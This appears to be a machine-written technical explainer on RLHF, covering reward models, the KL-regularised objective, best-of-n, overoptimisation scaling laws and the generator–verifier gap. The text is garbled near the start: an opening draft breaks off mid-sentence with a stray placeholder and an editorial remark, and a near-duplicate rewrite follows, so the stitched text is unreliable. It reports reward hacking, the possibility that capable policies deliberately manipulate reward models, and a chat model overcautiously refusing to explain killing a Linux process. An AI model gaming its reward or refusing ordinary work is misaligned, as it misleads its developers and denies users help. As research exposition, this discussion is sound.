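# Can a policy trained on a reward model outperform that model's judgement? The generator–verifier gap in RLHF

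## How a reward model trains a policy, and what outperforming it could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's opinions of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then answers new questions and is trained to raise the scores the reward model gives its answers. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action (here, each possible answer) a probability. Developers adopted RLHF because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is more helpful.

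There are three views on whether a policy can become better than the judgement of the reward model that trains it, and they conflict less than they seem to because "better" has a different meaning in each. One is that it can't, because that judgement is all the policy has to learn from. Another is that judging an output is easier than producing one, so a modest reward model can train an excellent policy. The third is that there is a limit, but it applies only to qualities the reward model cannot tell apart.

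### From comparisons to a score

Training usually starts from a model, called the reference policy, that has already learned to imitate good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next step, in which developers draw two answers to each prompt from this model and labellers mark the one they prefer. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

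To turn the comparisons into scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry formula. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a strength $r(x,y)$, and that a labeller prefers the first of two answers with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If the strengths are equal, each answer is preferred 50% of the time. An answer that is stronger by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one that is stronger by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. The reward model is often a copy of the reference policy with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

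Because only differences matter, the scores have no zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged, so a score of 3 is neither good nor bad in itself. More awkwardly, the formula assumes that all labellers share one scale of merit. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is unreasonable when the data come from many raters, though they still use the formula for most of their analysis. If half the labellers always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, the fitted scores will be equal, even though no labeller is indifferent.

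The score is therefore an estimate of true quality, meaning how good an answer is by the standard the designers care about. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this unknown quantity the "ground truth reward". They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly by true quality. Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training against such a model can be arbitrarily slow.

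### From a score to a policy

The next step is reinforcement learning. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with new answers. In the basic recipe, the labellers are not involved in this step.

The algorithm does not chase the score alone. It aims to maximise

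$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

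Why charge for movement at all? The reward model learned from answers that the reference policy gave, and further away its scores are less trustworthy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that without the penalty *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)PLACEHOLDER

That draft broke off with a stray placeholder in its last sentence. The complete section follows and replaces it.

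## How a reward model trains a policy, and what outperforming it could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People pick the better of two answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model on new questions, using the reward model's scores for its answers. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action (here, each possible answer) a probability. Developers adopted RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is more helpful.

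Some hold that a policy can't become better than the judgement of the reward model that scores it, since it has only that judgement to learn from. Others reply that judging is easier than producing, so a modest judge can train an excellent producer. A third view is that the reward model limits the policy only on qualities that the reward model can't tell apart. These views conflict less than they seem to, because each uses "better" in a different sense.

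### From comparisons to a score

Training usually starts from a model, called the reference policy, that has already learned to imitate good example answers. In the usual next step, developers draw two answers to each prompt from this model, and labellers mark the one they prefer (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). These comparisons are often easier to collect than example answers written by experts.

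To turn the comparisons into scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry formula. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a strength $r(x,y)$, and that a labeller prefers the first of two answers with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two strengths matters. Labellers split 50–50 between answers of equal strength, and they choose the stronger answer 73% of the time when it leads by 1 and 88% of the time when it leads by 2. The reward model is often a copy of the reference policy with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

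Because only differences matter, the scores have no zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing, so a score of 3 is neither good nor bad in itself. The formula also assumes that all labellers share one scale of merit. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is not reasonable when the data pool many raters, though they still use the formula for most of their analysis. If half the labellers always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, the fitted scores will be equal even though no labeller is indifferent.

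A reward model's score estimates an answer's true quality, meaning how good the answer is by the standard that the designers care about. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this unknown quality the "ground truth reward". They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as true quality does. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training against such a model can be arbitrarily slow.

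### From a score to a policy

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats with new answers. In the basic recipe, the labellers are no longer involved at this stage.

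The algorithm does not chase the score alone. It aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

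The penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy because the reward model learned from the reference policy's answers, and its scores are less trustworthy further away. Without the penalty, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Raising the score this way is called reward hacking. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a related term, overoptimisation, as training on a proxy objective until results on the true objective, which improved at first, get worse.

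The objective has an exact solution. If training worked perfectly, the policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words: take each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by exp(score/β), and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) has a short derivation. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero:

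$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

So the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability changes equals its score divided by β, plus a constant shared by all answers. This solution is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave.

Suppose the reference policy can write only three essays on a set topic, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1, these probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescaled to sum to 100%, which gives 18%, 29% and 53%. If β is 0.5, the top-scoring essay's probability rises to 80%. If β is 10, the probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, at 46%, 31% and 23%.

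Real training only approximates this. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is too many to enumerate, and the algorithms in use optimise substitutes for the objective. The formula is still the best short description of the goal of RLHF.

### Other ways to score, and other ways to use a score

Best-of-n needs no reinforcement learning. The developer draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so the procedure behaves like a new policy. The usual formula for the new policy's KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can give a value that is far too high. If there are only two possible answers and the original policy is equally likely to give either, the true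 divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n gets. Best-of-n does not in general reproduce the ideal RLHF policy, though *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a randomised version that approaches it as n grows.

The score can also come from something other than a reward model fitted to human choices, so "scorer" here means whatever supplies it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the judging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such judges on tasks where no program can check the answer. Where a program can check it, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes the two standard forms, in which a program either extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer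 key or runs code the policy wrote against a set of tests. The training objective can stay the same whichever scorer is used. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the RLHF and RLVR objectives differ only in the source of the reward.

A program that scores answers can make mistakes. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and a buggy program may pass an incomplete set of tests. Two numbers describe the mistakes of a scorer that only accepts or rejects: the true-positive rate, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

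Those rates don't show whether the policy can influence the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if no feature of the question or answer helps predict it beyond whether the answer is correct. A systematic error does depend on such features. For example, an examiner makes random errors through occasional inattention, but an examiner who passes any essay with a Latin motto at the top makes systematic errors that students will discover. Random errors therefore keep the same rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors can shift as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

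### Four things "outperform" could mean

A student writes many essays, the examiner marks each out of 20, and the student learns only from the marks. In what sense could the student outperform the examiner?

A policy cannot outperform a reward model by earning an average score above the highest score the model gives to any answer. That is impossible by definition, even with a perfect reward model, so this limit is not evidence of how good the policy's answers are.

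A policy might learn to write answers that its judge could never have written, because the judge only has to recognise that one answer is better than another. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge was a language model that got 66.7% of the validation problems right when asked to solve them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This result compares how well the two models solve problems, and doesn't show how often the judge's verdicts were correct.

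Outperforming the examiner could also mean that the student is right more often than the examiner's verdicts are. Suppose each essay defends a claim that is either true or false, and the examiner passes 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The examiner's verdicts are then right 80% of the time, whatever the proportion of true claims. The student could, in principle, still be right 95% of the time. Out of 100 essays, 95 would defend true claims and 77 would pass, and 19 of the 23 failures would be the examiner's mistakes. Whether training produces such a student depends heavily on whether the examiner's mistakes are random or systematic.

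Finally, the student might improve in a way that the examiner cannot recognise. Suppose an examiner who knows no statistics gives 14 to two essays that differ only in whether the analysis is sound. This is a blind spot, a difference in true quality that does not change the score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a simple version of the point for judges that are one part of a larger reward. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the judge does not affect their ranking. The marks give the student no reason to prefer the sound essay to the unsound one, but the student's statistics may still be good, either because they already were or because sound analysis tends to accompany something that the examiner does notice.

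In its interesting form, the view that the reward model is a ceiling holds that the policy inherits the reward model's errors and so cannot be right more often than the reward model's verdicts are. The fact that no answer can score above the maximum is sometimes mistaken for an argument for this view. The view that judging is easier than producing is about whether the policy can write what the reward model could not. A policy that does so does not refute the ceiling view, since a student can write far better than the examiner while repeating every false claim that the examiner lets through. The third view is about improvements that the reward model cannot recognise. It allows that the policy can surpass the reward model in both writing and reliability, and denies only that scores can steer training towards the better of two answers that receive the same score.

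### What is easier about judging

People who think judging an answer is easier than producing one usually appeal to the generation–verification gap, also called the generator–verifier gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complain that researchers speak of "the" gap in settings as different as factual recall, code and aesthetic taste. They sort gaps by subject matter, but for the dispute over RLHF it is more useful to ask what is supposed to be easier. There are three common answers.

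One reason is that checking an answer can take less computation than producing it. Checking that a list of a million numbers is in order takes 999,999 comparisons, while sorting it by comparisons can take more than 18 million. Far larger gaps would follow if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Most computer scientists believe it, but it is unproven. It is unclear how much of this applies to essays, since no one has a quick procedure for certifying that an essay is good. Davidson and colleagues treat such cases as a separate class. Their example is Shakespeare's prose, which people can recognise as brilliant without being able to reproduce it, but for which there is no objective measure of quality.

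The gap can also mean that learning to judge takes fewer examples than learning to produce. Swamy and colleagues illustrate a related point with a maze. Some successful routes are enough to show what counts as getting out, but learning to walk the maze takes examples that establish the right direction at every cell. The textbook argument is that a learner choosing among fewer candidate rules needs fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues admit that this argument is hard to apply here, because reward models are commonly as large as the policies they train and so have just as many rules to choose from. They respond that large neural networks tend to find simple rules first. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar when they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could supply it.

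In the remaining usage, the gap is a measured difference in accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) finds a positive gap whenever picking one answer from several gives higher accuracy than producing a single answer. This definition is generous because it counts a majority vote among the model's own answers as picking, even though voting doesn't check whether an answer is correct. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the improvement in average true quality when a verifier's scores reweight a generator's answers. If the weight is exp(score/β), the reweighted distribution is exactly the ideal RLHF policy described above. The weight can also be a simple accept or reject. If a model is right half the time and a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, two thirds of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is about 17 percentage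 points.

Directly comparing a model's accuracy as judge with its accuracy as producer is riskier, because a judge choosing between two options can score 50% by guessing. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by counting a judge as useful only if it beats the accuracy it would get by accepting every answer, which is 90% when one proposed answer in ten is wrong. The gap also depends on both the judge and the producer. Song and colleagues found that, with the judge held fixed, the gap shrank as the producer became more capable, and training is meant to make the producer more capable.

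## The case that the reward model is a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that rewarding an AI agent by judging its actions before seeing their results usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance, because the agent can't discover better strategies that its raters underrate. Information theory also supports the ceiling view, since a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data does. So do experiments in which prolonged training made a policy's answers worse.

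### Strategies that the raters underrate

Silver and Sutton object that raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert might mark down a cake recipe for an odd ingredient, even though everyone who tried the cake would have liked it. A reward model that predicts the expert's choices well will give the recipe a lower score too.

Training then makes the odd recipe rarer, even though it is the better one. Suppose the reference policy writes it once in 100 attempts, and the reward model, which matches the expert's taste, gives it 2 points less than every other recipe. If β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is 1, the ideal RLHF policy writes it about once in 730 attempts.

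Silver and Sutton's remedy is what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a materials-design agent's on the tensile strength measured by a simulator. People can still supply grounded rewards, as long as they report what happened to them. For example, someone who has eaten a cake and says it was tasty is better placed to judge it than an expert who has only read the recipe.

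Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more while interacting with a formal proving system. The proving system accepts any proof whose steps are all valid, however strange, so a proof can earn a reward without anyone appreciating its strategy.

This is a good argument about strategies that raters underrate, but it doesn't cover strategies they would never have thought of but would recognise as good on sight. If the expert reads the odd recipe and sees at once why it would work, the score goes up and training makes the recipe more common.

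Grounded rewards also have faults. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes exam results, likes and profit, but a tutor can raise exam results just by drilling past papers. They suggest that a neural network could combine the signals to suit each user's goal, and that the user's reports of satisfaction could correct the combination over time. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critic agrees that agents could become superhuman by learning from experience, but argues that this plan doesn't solve the hard part of steering them. Some tasks, such as writing an essay on the causes of the First World War, also leave little to measure afterwards.

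### What the comparisons contain

The information argument rests on the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $H$ be the labellers' preferences, $D$ the comparisons they made, $r$ the reward model and $\pi$ the policy. If each stage depends on the preferences only through the stage before it, then

$$I(H;\pi) \;\le\; I(H;r) \;\le\; I(H;D).$$

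Each training stage can lose information about human preferences but can't add any. The policy writes new answers during training, but the reward model scores them instead of people, so they add no new human opinions.

Swamy and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, because RLHF often works better than methods that skip the reward model. They also prove a more precise version of it. Any policy defines a scorer that rates each answer by the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. Suppose developers choose their reward model from exactly the scorers that the available policies define, and every optimisation finds the optimum. Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning will then produce the same policy as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons. In their experiments, training a reward model first did help, which they explain by judging answers being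 easier to learn than generating them.

The inequality doesn't say how good the policy's answers can be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on quality for a simplified setting. They imagine a pool of possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Labellers compare $M$ pairs. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability $p$, and the policy has to pick a relevant one. However cleverly it uses the comparisons, its expected gain over a policy that picks without regard to quality is at most

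$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence between the two policies.

The part with $M$ comes from the number of answers in the comparisons, which is at most $2M$, with about $2pM$ relevant to a given prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average when $N$ is large. Any answer outside the comparisons is a blind pick, so its expected quality is average. If every answer is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations and a million limit it to 5.4.

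This ceiling depends on the number of comparisons and how far the policy moves, but not on the labellers' error rate. Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit for labellers who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and so sometimes pick the worse answer. This noise lowers the gain that the best method can guarantee, but the guaranteed gain still grows with the data in the same way. They assume that labellers favour the better answer on average and that learning about one answer reveals nothing about another. The second assumption doesn't hold for real reward models, which are useful because they generalise.

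The data-processing inequality doesn't establish the ceiling view, for several reasons. One is that the comparisons are not the only data. The reward model and the policy usually both start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text about what people like, and about subjects such as medicine and algebra. A modest number of comparisons may be enough to bring out abilities the policy already has.

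Information also differs from accuracy. A reward model that always prefers the worse of two answers contains as much information about their order as a perfect one, because anyone who knew about the fault could reverse its verdicts. The inequality limits the information in all the verdicts combined, while the ceiling view compares the policy with one verdict at a time. A thousand verdicts that are each right 80% of the time can together settle a question almost for certain, provided their mistakes are independent.

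Extracting information also takes computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with, say, whether the message is an invitation. But a human reader can tell whether it is an invitation only from the plain version. Decrypting the message adds no information in the standard sense, but it gives the reader nearly all the information they can use.

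Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a learner with limited computation can gain structure it could not have used before by working out the consequences of a game's rules. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way, using only the rules and a learning algorithm, with no human games. Because both are simple to describe, standard information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues attribute this error to the standard measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computation.

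Reinforcement learning from human feedback could benefit in the same way. The comparisons might be enough to determine what an excellent answer is like, and training might supply the computation needed to find one. But AlphaZero had a perfect scorer, since the rules of chess define a win. If the reward model is flawed, extra computation also finds answers that score well because of its flaws.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

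An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A policy that searches harder for high scores will find more of both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of this search in models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old.

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

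The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The starting policy's score is set to zero. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ measures how fast the proxy's mistakes reduce that improvement. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy in the RLHF objective, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most of their runs.

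The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the value of $d$ at which the score peaks.) According to these formulas, the whole gain disappears when $d$ reaches twice its value at the peak under best-of-n, or about 2.7 times its value at the peak under reinforcement learning. Beyond that, the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from.

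Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that it still fitted. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. They concede that it probably fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ fit proxies of every size, so a larger proxy moves the peak further out and raises it if the peak is beyond $d = 1$. As a hypothetical example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and its height increases from 1.36 to 1.79.

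More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, while training on the same ones four times didn't. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues looked for such a rule in the height of the peak. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the peak grows with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so for this proxy the experiment is much better evidence of steeply diminishing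 returns than of the exact formula. The trend held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers throughout and did not train any policies.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. This suggests that the limited comparisons are partly responsible for the decline.

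### Why an accurate reward model can still mislead

Ordinary noise in a proxy's score would not make true quality fall as the score rises. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true quality on average, however high the score gets. Gao and colleagues use a general version of this calculation to argue that such noise can explain why true quality rises less than the score, but not why it would decline.

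They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, however long the answer gets. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

A reward model can make this kind of mistake and still have a tiny average error. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers is terrible, with a true value of −10, but the reward model scores it 20. Every other answer has a true value of 0 and scores 0. The average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.00003, which would look excellent in any test. Yet with a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the ideal RLHF policy gives the terrible answer 99.8% of the time. With a coefficient of 2, it does so about 2% of the time. A low average error on the reference policy's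 answers doesn't guarantee a low average error on the trained policy's answers, because training changes how often the policy gives each answer.

The KL penalty can prevent disastrous over-optimization, at least when the answers that the reward model overrates are rare enough under the reference policy. But when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

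Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the larger policy gained less, having started from a better position. They compared only two sizes, however, and thought none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that more capable models might, and warned against extrapolating their curves that far.

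### What the peak measures

Gao and colleagues' curve shows how much the policy's answers improved from the start, as scored by the gold model. The experiment doesn't show that the top of the curve matches the proxy's own ability, so it isn't evidence that the policy can't exceed that ability. A proxy with 12 million parameters improved a policy with 6 billion, and a model 500 times smaller than the policy is unlikely to have been able to write answers as good.

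The height of the peak also depends on the optimization method. Against the same proxy, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n did, so at least the lower peak was not the limit of what the proxy's judgement allowed. Razin and colleagues also found that the more accurate of two reward models does not always train the better policy, and that which one works better can depend on the initial policy. A reward model therefore doesn't have a single level of judgement that could serve as the ceiling for every policy.

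None of this refutes the more interesting version of the ceiling view, that a policy can't be right more often than its reward model's verdicts. Gao and colleagues measured average scores, not how often answers were right, so their curves can't settle whether it is true. They did show that a policy can get worse while its score improves. To stop optimising when quality peaks, developers need evidence of quality besides that score.

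The gold score was itself only a stand-in for what people want. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was a sponge, which is the correct answer. Its top answer out of 100 was a tornado, which the gold model correctly gave a low score. Its top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so a policy trained on real human labels can also go wrong because of that mismatch.

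Lambert and Calandra (2023) also discuss mismatches in *The Alignment Ceiling*, but despite the title, their claim differs from Silver and Sutton's. They object that developers assume success at one stage of RLHF will carry over to the next, and from training to evaluation, although nobody has shown that it does. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because it confused stopping a program with killing a living thing. They propose bringing the stages into line with one another. The mismatch could remain even if the policy were right more often than its reward model, because developers might still be rewarding something that users don't want.

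## The case that judging is easier than producing

People who reject the ceiling view argue that recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one, so a judge's writing ability doesn't limit the policy it trains. They are therefore not surprised when a reward model improves a policy 500 times its size. The argument predates language models and holds much better for some tasks than for others.

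### Quick to check, slow to find

On a map of 30 towns, some of them joined by roads, a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Checking a proposed trip takes a minute or two, because it only means confirming that every town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. Finding a valid trip can be much harder. There are about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$ round trips to consider, and although good methods skip nearly all of them, nobody knows a method that is quick on every map.

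Computer scientists put this problem in a class called NP, for which the number of steps needed to check a proposed solution grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve that quickly. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no method for finding Hamiltonian cycles is quick on every map. The conjecture concerns the hardest maps of each size, so it doesn't rule out a quick search on any particular one. Swamy and colleagues trace the idea that producing is often harder than checking to a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, in which Gödel asked how fast a machine could search for proofs.

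Reinforcement learning has its own version of the idea. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer from good behaviour the reward it maximises. They argued for this over simply copying the behaviour because the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A reward for driving might be a weighted sum of progress, collisions, speeding and discomfort, which takes four numbers to write down. Driving itself needs a suitable response to every combination of road, weather and traffic. Copied behaviour may be useless in a city with unfamiliar junctions, but the same reward still applies there.

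A simple reward can still be wrong. Ng and Russell describe the set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which is the simplest possible reward but makes every way of driving optimal, including driving into a wall.

### Leike's assumption

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases a plan for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, on the same asymmetry. The plan assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier for people than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" here means taking less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notion of difficulty in complexity theory. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves.

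A person can judge the outcome of a task without knowing how to do it nearly perfectly, as a demonstrator must, because the training algorithm can work out which of a hundred moves won the game. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. An expert who scored moves one at a time would have marked it down, as Silver and Sutton fear. But anyone who knows the rules can count the points at the end of the game, so in this case whether the judge scores each move or the final result matters more than how well the judge plays.

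Judging is no easier than producing for yes-or-no questions, because anyone who can reliably tell whether "yes" is the right answer can already answer the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can restore the asymmetry by also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to come up with.

Leike argued more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Football crowds can tell which side is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. The most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Separate committees judging the same papers still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

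That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most of them. Committees can also agree because they make the same mistake. Even so, the reviewers seem to have done better than chance with about 1% of the authors' effort.

### A scorer that can't prove anything

AlphaProof, the theorem-proving system that Silver and Sutton cite, is the extreme case. It learned from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from the rules. The kernel has no method for choosing what to try next, so it can't find proofs.

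Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a version of the Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number of training problems as 80 million. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and was trained on each one that Lean verified, which helped it solve harder problems.

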